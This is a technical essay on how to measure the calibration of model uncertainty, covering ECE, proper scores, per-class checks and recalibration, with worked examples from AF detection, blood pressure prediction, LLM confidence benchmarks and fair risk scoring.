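Newer models are still poorly calibrated on particular kinds of question. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. The ECE was 39.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model tested, and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but its ECE of 34.1 points is low only compared with those of other models. Nearly all of these errors are due to overconfidence, so they are easy to see in a test made up of such questions. In a general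 test, the same models' underconfidence on easier questions could hide them.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the gap between stated confidence and accuracy separately for four types of multiple-choice question. Its figures for each type are rough because it has only 200 questions, about 50 per type. Among the 15 models it covers, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

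Open research problems are an extreme case of hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it try 87 of them. Its probabilities were much too high, though they tended to be higher for the conjectures it went on to resolve. A mathematician could have used these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would resolve.

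## Why can the best uncertainty method change with the scale of assessment?

Suppose again that a model correctly answers 90% of anatomy questions and 50% of an equal number of dosage questions. Two methods estimate its confidence. Method A assigns 70% to every answer. Method B assigns 85% to anatomy answers and 45% to dosage answers, so it separates the two subjects but is five points too low on both.

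| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Average gap within subjects | 0.20 | 0.05 | B |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1725 | B |

B's two confidence levels fall into different bins, each with a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is 0.05. Its expected squared error is $(0.85-0.9)^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0925$ for anatomy and $(0.45-0.5)^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2525$ for doses, and its Brier score is the average of the two. A's expected squared error is 0.13 for anatomy and 0.29 for doses.

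This reversal is real, because none of the three measures is faulty. The three-part decomposition of the Brier score gives A no calibration loss but a grouping loss of 0.04, which the ECE does not measure. It gives B a calibration loss of 0.0025 and no grouping loss.

B's error is also much easier to correct. Adding five points to all its confidences makes it exact in both subjects and lowers its Brier score to 0.17. No adjustment based on confidence alone can do the same for A. Someone who chose by ECE would therefore keep A, the method that recalibration cannot improve.

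### One correction for every group

Recalibration can itself cause a reversal. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression each learn one function $g$, which turns a stated confidence into a corrected one, from held-out cases of all groups pooled together. Suppose several groups contain cases with the stated confidence $s$. Group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of these cases, and the model is right on a fraction $a_k$ of them. The corrected value with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome,

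$$g(s) = \sum_k w_k\, a_k.$$

Isotonic regression fits this value at every confidence level as closely as a non-decreasing $g$ allows. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it usually cannot match the value at every level. Both methods give groups that need different corrections a compromise, which the largest group influences most.

Suppose a diagnostic model assigns 90% confidence to its diagnosis of each of 1,000 patients at two hospitals. It is right for 90% of the 800 patients at the large hospital and 60% of the 200 at the small one. The pooled accuracy is 84%, so recalibration lowers every confidence to 84%.

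| Measure | Before (90%) | After (84%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| Gap at the large hospital | 0 | 0.06 |
| Gap at the small hospital | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average gap within hospitals, weighted by patients | 0.06 | 0.096 |
| Brier score | 0.138 | 0.1344 |

The ECE falls to zero, but the average gap within hospitals rises by more than half, because the estimates for 800 patients were correct and are now too low. The Brier score still improves because squaring gives most weight to the large gap at the small hospital. Whether recalibration made the model less reliable locally depends on how we combine the groups. The weighted average gap gets worse, the largest gap gets smaller, and the unweighted average stays at 0.15. If both hospitals had needed the same correction, these measures would not have conflicted.

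*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected value of a proper score into calibration error and *refinement error*, the part due to imperfect separation of the classes. A recalibration function receives only the model's predictions, so it cannot reduce the refinement error, though it can increase it by giving the same new value to predictions that used to differ. If recalibration improves the proper score of a fixed model, the calibration error must therefore have fallen. This can happen even when predictions for some groups get worse, as in the hospital example.

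### Atrial fibrillation and pulse signals

Bench and colleagues found much larger reversals when they compared eight techniques on pulse signals. For atrial fibrillation (AF), the eight techniques gave eight combinations. Quantile regression and conformal prediction intervals apply only to the blood pressure task, while temperature scaling and isotonic regression were each combined with both dropout and ensembles. The researchers trained two networks, the fairly simple AlexNet and a larger ResNet. The signals came from a wrist-worn device, and no person's recordings appeared in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets.

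They computed the ECE over all 15,377 test recordings and then separately for recordings without AF and with AF.

| Method | AlexNet, overall | AlexNet, without AF / with AF | ResNet, overall | ResNet, without AF / with AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.102 / 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.042 / 0.193 |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 0.023 / 0.222 | 0.087 | 0.060 / 0.139 |
| Ensemble | 0.076 | 0.026 / 0.237 | 0.074 | 0.013 / 0.186 |
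| Dropout + temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.150 / 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.090 / 0.116 |
| Dropout + isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.229 / 0.338 | 0.055 | 0.207 / 0.288 |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.081 | 0.162 / 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.127 / 0.083 |
| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.238 / 0.346 | 0.050 | 0.182 / 0.264 |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.245 / 0.295 | 0.055 | 0.209 / 0.247 |

With AlexNet, dropout followed by isotonic regression had the lowest overall ECE, 0.048, but its errors within the two classes were 0.229 and 0.338. Plain dropout had a higher overall ECE, 0.071, but much lower errors within the classes. With ResNet, the ensemble showed the same pattern. On both networks, the three methods with the lowest overall ECE had the three highest errors in each class. All three use isotonic regression, since Venn-ABERS prediction is built from it.

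Temperature scaling, by contrast, left the overall ECE of the ResNet ensemble almost unchanged, but it lowered the ECE for recordings with AF from 0.186 to 0.083 and raised the ECE for recordings without AF from 0.013 to 0.127.

Such large errors can cancel when the two classes are pooled. After isotonic regression, AlexNet with dropout was right on 95% of the recordings without AF and 36% of those with AF. If all the gaps within each class have the same sign, its average confidence must have been roughly 70% in both classes. It would then have been underconfident by 0.229 on the 62% of recordings without AF and overconfident by 0.338 on the other 38%. Weighted by these shares, the errors are 0.143 and 0.127, so only about 0.015 remains in the pooled average.

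Isotonic regression also changed the diagnoses. AlexNet with plain dropout recognised 54% of the recordings with AF, but only 36% after isotonic regression, because many of the predicted probabilities of AF dropped below 50%. The network still ranked recordings by risk about as well as before, so a clinic could compensate by lowering the threshold for diagnosing AF.

### Was the AF reversal real?

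For AlexNet with dropout, isotonic regression improved the overall negative log-likelihood from 0.880 to 0.734. The negative log-likelihood worsened from 0.434 to 0.524 for recordings without AF, but improved from 1.615 to 1.081 for those with AF, even though the ECE for recordings with AF got worse. The negative log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a network gives AF a probability of 1% and the patient has it, the penalty is 4.6, but at 20% it is 1.6.

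In the example of methods A and B, the method with the smaller errors within groups had the better proper score, whereas here the method with the smaller overall ECE does. However, sorting recordings by their true class is a questionable test, because even perfect probabilities can show large gaps in it. The table alone therefore doesn't show that isotonic regression made the probabilities worse for any group that a doctor could identify in advance.

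Another reversal in the study comes from a faulty measure. The *uncertainty calibration error* (UCE) uses entropy, which describes how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the classes. For two classes, the UCE scales entropy to between 0 and 1, halves it and compares it with the share of wrong answers. All the recalibrated methods did badly by this measure. On AlexNet, the plain ensemble had the best value, 0.043, while every recalibrated method had a value of at least 0.124.

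But a perfectly calibrated model can also do badly on the UCE. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Half its scaled entropy is 0.36 and its error rate is 0.20, so its UCE is 0.16. If it stated 92% confidence for the same answers, its UCE would be almost zero. Overconfidence therefore improves the UCE, and the networks were overconfident before recalibration. Bench and colleagues also blame this mismatch between entropy and error rate. They included a related measure that compares the predicted entropy with the entropy of the observed split into right and wrong answers, and its results resembled those of the ECE.

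The study is also limited by its small number of test subjects. The 9,580 test recordings without AF come from only 5 people, and the 5,797 with AF come from 19. One person with an unusual pulse could change the figures considerably, so small differences between methods mean little. The difference between isotonic regression and the plain methods is large and appears on both networks, but the study tested both networks on the same 24 people.

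Bench and colleagues also tested each method at only one setting per network, such as a dropout rate of 20% for AlexNet and 5% for ResNet, and note that other settings could change the comparison. They averaged the errors of the two classes and named the ResNet ensemble, with or without temperature scaling, as the most reliable. In their rounded figures, plain dropout on ResNet has the same average error as the plain ensemble, 0.0995.

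### Coverage and ENCE for blood pressure

For numerical predictions, the closest equivalent of the ECE is the *expected normalised calibration error*, or ENCE. Sort the predictions by their stated standard deviation and divide them into $M$ bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin, compute the root mean square of the stated standard deviations, $\mathrm{RMV}_j$, and the root-mean-square error, $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$. Then average the relative gaps:

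$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j - \mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}.$$

Suppose a model's predicted uncertainty is 6 mmHg for half its blood pressure predictions and 8 mmHg for the other half, but the root-mean-square error is 7.07 mmHg in both halves. Over all predictions, the mean squared uncertainty and the mean squared error are both 50, so the model passes the pooled check. Within the two halves, the gaps between uncertainty and error are 0.18 and 0.12 of the predicted uncertainty, which gives an ENCE of 0.15. The ENCE tests consistency, not adaptivity, and its value can also depend on the number of bins, which Bench and colleagues set to 15.

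The blood pressure data came from surgical patients, and a sensor inside an artery provided the true values. In the first version of the task, the same 1,293 patients appear in the training, calibration and test sets. The table shows four of the ResNet results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Coverage is the percentage of true values that fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, which should be 68.3%. A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better.

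| Method | Coverage (target 68.3%) | ENCE | CRPS | Mean absolute error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 65.5% | 0.133 | 6.63 | 9.28 |
| Single network + conformal prediction | 68.3% | 0.073 | 6.62 | 9.28 |
| Quantile regression + temperature scaling | 71.1% | 0.027 | 6.71 | 9.38 |
| Dropout | 74.1% | 0.062 | 5.99 | 8.38 |

A different method did best on each measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction had the best coverage, quantile regression with temperature scaling had the lowest ENCE, and dropout had the best CRPS. With AlexNet, conformal prediction on the single network again had the best coverage at this level (68.4%), but its ENCE was 0.037. Quantile regression with isotonic regression had the lowest ENCE (0.016), with a coverage of 69.8%.

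Part of this disagreement comes from how the methods work. The conformal procedure in this study moves both ends of every interval outwards or inwards by one fixed amount, chosen to give the right coverage over all held-out cases. This can correct the average width, but not an error that differs between narrow and wide intervals. Dropout's advantage in CRPS comes at least partly from its predictions being closer to the true blood pressure.

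Another part probably comes from the conversion between intervals and standard deviations, for which Bench and colleagues assumed a bell curve. If errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, about 76% of them lie within one standard deviation. A method with the right standard deviation would then have too much coverage, while the conversion would give a method with the right coverage too small a standard deviation and therefore a worse ENCE.

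The results for quantile regression with temperature scaling fit this explanation. The method's coverage was too high at one standard deviation but almost exactly right at two (95.2% against a target of 95.4%).

Bench and colleagues also plotted individual errors against the stated uncertainties. They found that the errors varied widely at each level of uncertainty, and concluded that none of the methods was reliable at this smallest scale. But wide scatter alone is weak evidence of unreliability, because a standard deviation describes a spread of possible errors and each prediction has only one. Even when a standard deviation of 8 mmHg is correct, some errors will be near zero and others above 16 mmHg.

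### Why recalibration failed on unseen patients

In the second version of the task, the calibration set contained 45 patients and the test set contained 144 others. The coverage target was again 68.3%. Recalibration now made the ResNet's uncertainty estimates for systolic pressure worse.

| Method | Coverage before → after | ENCE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, then temperature scaling | 68.3% → 63.5% | 0.041 → 0.107 |
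| Single network, then conformal prediction | 64.9% → 58.9% | 0.109 → 0.231 |
| Quantile regression, then conformal prediction | 64.9% → 60.8% | 0.099 → 0.173 |

Conformal prediction's guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new cases to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they could swap places without changing the statistics. Recordings from different patients may not meet this condition. The calibration set had 16,200 recordings, but they came from only 45 patients, with 360 recordings each, and recordings from one person tend to resemble each other.

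If the network happened to make smaller errors on those 45 patients than on most others, recalibration would narrow the intervals for everyone. That matches the fall in coverage in the table and explains why the same procedures worked when all sets contained the same patients. Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients were too different, but they do not rule out a fault in how they implemented the methods, so they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

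Temperature scaling more than doubled the ensemble's calibration error, as measured by the ENCE, but raised its CRPS only from 8.71 to 8.72. Much of the CRPS depends on the error of the prediction itself, which temperature scaling doesn't change.

### How often do calibration measures disagree?

In the AF comparison, replacing the ECE with another measure of confidence calibration made little difference, while changing the group of recordings had a far larger effect. Bench and colleagues also computed the adaptive calibration error and a smoothed ECE that uses no bins. On AlexNet, all three measures ranked the methods in the same order, except that Venn-ABERS and the ensemble with isotonic regression swapped second and third place.

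This agreement does not hold for every task. Nixon and colleagues compared eight recalibration techniques on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 32 versions of the calibration error. The techniques' rankings differed dramatically between versions. One possible reason is the number of classes. With two classes, the probability of the chosen class determines the other, but with ten, some measures check only the chosen class while others include the other nine probabilities.

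Berta and colleagues found an especially clear conflict between the ECE and the Brier score. Their benchmark contains almost 2,000 experiments, each with one trained model and one data set. The largest part, with 832 experiments, applies eight types of model to yes-or-no questions about data in tables. Each ranking has 20 entries, made up of 19 recalibration methods and the unadjusted model.

| Method | Rank by ECE | Change in ECE | Rank by Brier score | Change in Brier score |
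|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning with equal numbers per bin | 1st | −0.0244 | 20th | +0.0044 |
| Quadratic scaling | 13th | −0.0092 | 1st | −0.0036 |

Histogram binning replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed there. This brings the predictions close to the observed frequencies but erases differences between cases in the same bin, which makes binning a little more like method A. Binning also reduced accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Quadratic scaling fits a smooth curve, which preserves more of these differences. Its lead in the ranking is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its average improvement in Brier score includes zero.

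The same binning method improved the Brier score by 0.026 in a smaller set of 13 image-classification experiments. The original probabilities were so poor that even a crude correction helped. The best recalibration method can therefore depend on how badly calibrated the original model was.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) applied four recalibration methods to numerical predictions from ensembles trained on 16 real data sets. It compared 13 measures before and after recalibration, ignoring changes of 3% or less. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these methods look successful by choosing which measure to report.

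Some of these conflicts do not concern calibration, because some of the 13 measures, such as root-mean-square error and interval width, describe accuracy or sharpness. Proper scores often changed little, while measures based on coverage or bins changed more. Wibbeke and colleagues also report weak or negative correlations between some measures, but those correlations compare rankings of data sets, not of uncertainty methods. A data set with easily predictable values can have a good CRPS and poor coverage, but this does not imply that the two measures would rank two methods differently.

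To find out which measures are most trustworthy, they generated predictions with a known amount of random error and then distorted them, for example by multiplying all the standard deviations by 0.9. The ENCE and the *coverage width-based criterion* (CWC) were among the measures that detected the distortions most consistently. They recommend using the ENCE with at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

One of the distortions multiplies every prediction by 0.9, which can make noisy predictions more accurate. If the true value is 10 and predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, their mean squared error is 25. After multiplication by 0.9, they scatter around 9 with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the mean squared error falls to 21.25. Several proper scores improved under this distortion. The researchers count that as a mistake, but some of the improvements may have been correct.

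Both of the successful measures can also produce misleading rankings. The CWC multiplies the average interval width by a penalty when coverage is below its target. With the usual setting, this penalty roughly doubles the value for an interval method with 94.9% coverage but doesn't apply at 95%. The ENCE misses errors that depend on anything except the stated uncertainty. The earlier model that gives every patient a standard deviation of 8 mmHg has an ENCE of zero, although its uncertainty is wrong for both age groups.

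### Can one method be best on every measure?

The best method does not always change with the scale of assessment. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared its own recalibration method with 20 others on 15 image classifiers. The method sorts the predicted probabilities of all classes and moves a window of 200 values along the list. In each window it compares the average probability with the share of those events that happened, then trains an adjustment to reduce the differences. The adjustment keeps the order of the classes for each image, so it doesn't change the classifier's answers.

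The comparison included ten measures of top-label calibration, which concerns only the probability of the chosen class. For each classifier, Huang and colleagues divided the error after recalibration by the error before it, then averaged the ratios. Their method had the lowest average on all ten measures. These averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, so the method removed more than 60% of the error on average on every measure.

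The lead of h-calibration was sometimes very small. On the version of the ECE with equal numbers of cases per bin, its ratio was 0.245, against 0.248 for a method based on Gaussian processes. On the measure the researchers examine in most detail, h-calibration came first for only 7 of the 15 classifiers and second for 3.

The rankings of the older methods did change between measures. Bayesian binning had the second-worst ratio of all 21 methods on the equal-count ECE, 1.03, meaning it slightly increased the error. On average class-wise calibration error, which checks the predicted probability of each class against its frequency, it had the second-best ratio, 0.68. The h-calibration method was best on both, but the researchers selected one version of the trained adjustment for the top-label measures and another for the class-wise measures. A user who needs one set of probabilities for both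 purposes might see a smaller advantage.

Huang and colleagues do not use the Brier score to judge calibration, because a better score may come from better separation of the classes. Berta and colleagues recommend it for comparing recalibration methods. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because recalibrating a fixed model cannot improve the separation. The Brier score is therefore suitable for comparing two adjustments of the same network, but it can mislead when comparing the calibration of a dropout network with that of an ensemble, because one may separate the classes better than the other.

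All ten top-label measures compare confidence with accuracy, using no other information about the images. Method A, which assigns 70% confidence to every answer, would have almost no error on measures of this kind, given enough data. Performing best on all ten is good evidence of global calibration, but it doesn't show whether the method is also the most reliable for a particular type of image.

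## Can reliability be judged separately for each true class?

Researchers use "per-class calibration" for two different checks. For networks that look for atrial fibrillation (AF) in pulse signals, one check collects all recordings that a network gives a 20% probability of AF and counts how many show AF. The other collects all recordings that show AF and compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on them. Only the first check tests calibration. The second groups recordings by true class, so even a forecaster who knows every patient's exact risk can do badly on it.

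### Class-wise and top-label calibration

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, call a classifier *class-wise calibrated* if, for every class $k$ and every probability $q$,

$$P\bigl(Y = k \mid \hat p_k(X) = q\bigr) = q,$$

where $\hat p_k(X)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. To measure the error, sort all $n$ cases into $M$ bins by their predicted probability of class $k$. In each bin $B_{m,k}$, compare the average predicted probability, $\mathrm{prob}_k$, with the share of cases that belong to the class, $\mathrm{freq}_k$. Then repeat this for all $K$ classes and take the average:

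$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{prob}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|.$$

Class-wise calibration error covers probabilities that ordinary ECE leaves out. Suppose a model gives 200 skin lesions an 80% probability of being a mole, 10% of being a wart and 10% of being a melanoma. If 160 are moles and 40 are melanomas, the model's 80% confidence exactly matches its accuracy. But melanoma is twice as common as predicted, and the class-wise error includes this gap.

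Kull and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject the hypothesis that the classifier's confidence was calibrated, but it clearly rejected class-wise calibration. The probabilities for two of the classes were wrong in opposite directions, which a single temperature cannot correct.

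Class-wise ECE is hard to interpret when there are many classes. The predicted probabilities of all classes add up to 1 for each case, and so do the true class frequencies over the whole data set. The average calibration error over $K$ classes therefore cannot exceed $2/K$. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 0.002, so even a badly calibrated model gets a tiny value.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, propose a check that stays closer to what a user sees. A model reports a class together with its confidence, so they group cases by both. With $c(X)$ the predicted class and $h(X)$ its confidence, a model is *top-label calibrated* if

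$$P\bigl(Y = c(X) \mid c(X), h(X)\bigr) = h(X).$$

In their example, a model diagnoses half the patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first half and for everyone in the second. The ECE is 0, because 60% of all diagnoses are correct. The top-label version is 0.4, because the confidence is off by 0.4 for each disease. A patient diagnosed with disease 1 wants to know how often *that* diagnosis is right, which the ordinary ECE doesn't measure.

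A milder version occurred in a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence nearly matched accuracy, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, the top-label error was often two to three times the ECE. Part of that difference is probably due to chance. About 92% of the ResNet's predictions had confidence above 0.9, so splitting the remaining bins by class leaves few images in each group, and random gaps in these small groups add to the measured error.

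The checks differ in how they group cases:

| Check | Groups cases by | Example of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Confidence | All diagnoses with 80% confidence |
| Top-label calibration | Predicted class and confidence | All diagnoses of "mole" with 80% confidence |
| Class-wise calibration | Predicted probability of one class | All patients with a 10% predicted probability of melanoma |
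| Sorting by true class | The class a case turns out to have | All patients who have melanoma |

A doctor can tell which group a new patient belongs to in every row but the last. To place the patient among the melanoma cases, she would already need to know the diagnosis.

Papers sometimes confuse the last two rows. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) describes class-wise calibration as grouping samples by their true class label, but cites Kull and colleagues, whose definition groups them by predicted probability.

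### How a perfect forecaster fails

Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a 60% risk of a disease and the other 500 have a 10% risk. Of the high-risk patients, 300 are sick and 200 are healthy. Of the low-risk patients, 50 are sick and 450 are healthy. A perfect forecaster states exactly these risks. Her implied diagnosis is "sick" with a confidence of 0.6 for high-risk patients and "healthy" with a confidence of 0.9 for low-risk ones. She is right for 60% of the high-risk patients and 90% of the low-risk ones, so her ECE is 0.

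Now compute the ECE for the 350 sick patients alone. The 300 from the high-risk group all have a correct diagnosis with a confidence of 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The 50 from the low-risk group all have a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.9. The result is

$$\frac{300 \times 0.4 + 50 \times 0.9}{350} = \frac{165}{350} \approx 0.47.$$

For the 650 healthy patients, 200 have a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.6 and 450 have a correct one with a confidence of 0.9:

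$$\frac{200 \times 0.6 + 450 \times 0.1}{650} = \frac{165}{650} \approx 0.25.$$

A second forecaster says 90% instead of 60%. His confidence is then 0.9 for every patient, so all patients fall into one bin. He makes the same diagnoses, and 750 of the 1,000 are correct, which gives an overall ECE of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Among the sick he is right for 300 of 350, or 85.7%, a gap of 0.04. Among the healthy he is right for 450 of 650, or 69.2%, a gap of 0.21.

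| Forecaster | Overall ECE | ECE among the sick | ECE among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (60% and 10%) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerating (90% and 10%) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The exaggerating forecaster looks better in both true classes, although his forecasts are worse.

Some of his advantage arises because his correct and incorrect diagnoses share a bin, where their errors cancel. Sorting patients by the stated probability of disease instead keeps the 90% and 10% forecasts apart. His errors are then (300 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9)/350 = 0.21 among the sick and (200 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.1)/650 = 0.35 among the healthy, while hers stay the same. He now does worse on the healthy, but his average error over all 1,000 patients is still lower, at 0.30 compared with her 0.33.

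The reason is that everyone in a true class has the same outcome. Among the sick, the observed frequency of disease is 100% in every bin, so any forecast below 100% counts as an error. Among the healthy, any forecast above 0% does. The average of these errors over all patients is the mean distance between forecast and outcome. For a patient with true risk $q$ and stated risk $p$, its expected value is

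$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q).$$

If $q$ is above 0.5, this gets smaller as $p$ rises, and the best forecast is 100%. If $q$ is below 0.5, the best forecast is 0%. The measure therefore favours false certainty and is not a proper scoring rule.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The same problem affects numerical forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, which gives forecasters a reason to always predict one. They simulated a quantity that is partly predictable and compared three forecasters. The first knows the predictable part and forecasts it correctly. The second knows only the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation to it.

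| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Using a proper score such as the CRPS does not prevent this when the evaluator selects cases by outcome. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

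For yes-or-no forecasts, the effect of such weights is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator takes the average Brier score of the sick and the average Brier score of the healthy, then gives the two equal importance. In the example above, each sick patient then has a weight of 1/350 and each healthy one a weight of 1/650. The forecast with the best expected score for a patient with true risk $q$ is

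$$p = \frac{q/350}{q/350 + (1-q)/650}.$$

To do well, a forecaster has to overstate the risk, reporting 74% when the true risk is 60% and 17% when it is 10%.

Sorting by forecast causes no such problem, because calibration fixes how often it should rain after a 70% forecast. It doesn't fix what the average forecast should have been on the days when it rained. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. Every item that sold zero units had a forecast above zero, so all these forecasts look too high, even if each was the correct expected value. In general, the right average forecast for a given outcome depends on how common different forecasts are. A small dealer that sells ten luxury cars in a day probably expected to sell far fewer, while a supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice probably expected to sell far more.

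The distortion is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues simulated a highly predictable quantity, the perfect forecaster came first even on the extreme cases. Sorting by true class is therefore fairly harmless for a classifier that is almost always right, and most misleading for difficult diagnoses, where reliable uncertainty matters most. To evaluate forecasts of extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scores that give more weight to a range of *possible* values but still include every case. With a CRPS weighted towards the same high values, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

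### Calibration and equal treatment of groups

Averages within a true class also play a central part in the debate about fair risk scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider two groups of people and three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition (the true positives) get the same average score in both groups.
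- People who do not have it (the true negatives) get the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three requirements for a risk score used on two groups. The score should be calibrated within each group, people who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or if the condition is equally common in both groups.

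Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short argument for this. Let $\mu$ be the share of sick people in a group. Let $c_{\text{fn}}$ be the average of $1-p$ among the sick and $c_{\text{fp}}$ the average of $p$ among the healthy. These are the amounts of probability that the forecasts put on the wrong answer. Among people with a calibrated forecast of $p$, a share $p$ is sick, and each of them adds $1-p$ to the total for the sick. A share $1-p$ is healthy, and each adds $p$ to the total for the healthy. Both totals are $p(1-p)$ per person, so

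$$\mu\, c_{\text{fn}} = (1-\mu)\, c_{\text{fp}}.$$

In the example of the perfect forecaster, both sides of the equation equal 0.165, and $c_{\text{fn}}$ and $c_{\text{fp}}$ are the 0.47 and 0.25 calculated above. If two groups have the same $c_{\text{fn}}$ and $c_{\text{fp}}$ but different $\mu$, the equation can hold for both only if all the errors are zero.

Suppose the 1,000 patients above attend clinic A, while clinic B has 200 patients with a 60% risk and 800 with a 10% risk. The perfect forecaster again states every risk correctly.

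| | Share sick | Average stated risk among the sick | Average stated risk among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 35% | 53% | 25% |
| Clinic B | 20% | 40% | 15% |

Patients with the same true risk get the same forecast at both clinics. Sick patients at clinic B still get lower forecasts on average than sick patients at clinic A, because more of clinic B's sick patients had a low true risk.

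Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration can coexist with *one* of the two equal averages. Their method withholds information from random members of the group with the better forecasts and gives them the group's base rate instead. To bring the average for sick patients at clinic A down to 40%, the forecaster would have to tell a random 72% of that clinic's patients that their risk is 35%. They call their solution unsatisfactory for this reason.

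The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received higher risk estimates on average than white defendants. Other analysts replied that the estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true. When reoffending rates differ between the groups, any calibrated but imperfect score will produce some imbalance of this kind.

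### The pulse-signal results again

Bench and colleagues calculated errors separately for recordings with and without AF. For AlexNet with dropout, isotonic regression increased both errors. It also lowered accuracy on recordings with AF from 54% to 36% and raised accuracy on the others from 86% to 95%.

These changes in accuracy explain much of the result. Assuming all the gaps within a class have the same sign, average confidence on the AF recordings fell from about 76% to 70%, which would have reduced the calibration error if accuracy had stayed at 54%. The error grew because the network missed more cases of AF. On recordings without AF, the rise in accuracy increased the error because the network's confidence was now below its accuracy.

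These numbers measure calibration poorly, as a comparison with an ideal model shows. Suppose the ideal model has the same accuracy as AlexNet after isotonic regression, 36% for cases with AF and 95% for cases without. Then 81% of its AF diagnoses and 71% of its no-AF diagnoses would be correct. If it stated exactly these percentages as its confidences, it would be perfectly calibrated for each diagnosis, and its overall ECE would be 0. But if the cases were sorted by true class, with the two confidence levels in separate bins, its ECE would be 0.52 with AF and 0.32 without, both worse than the real network's 0.34 and 0.23.

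Bench and colleagues also found the uncertainty estimates generally less reliable for AF, and concluded that the techniques favour the more common class. But the equation from Pleiss and colleagues implies that even true probabilities put more weight on the wrong answer, on average, in the rarer class. With AF in 38% of the test recordings, the average probability given to the wrong answer would be about 1.6 times as high in recordings with AF as in those without it. The lower reliability for AF is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the techniques. Bench and colleagues' choice of the ResNet ensemble as the most reliable method is weakly supported for the same reason, because it rests on the average ECE of the two true classes, which can reward overconfidence.

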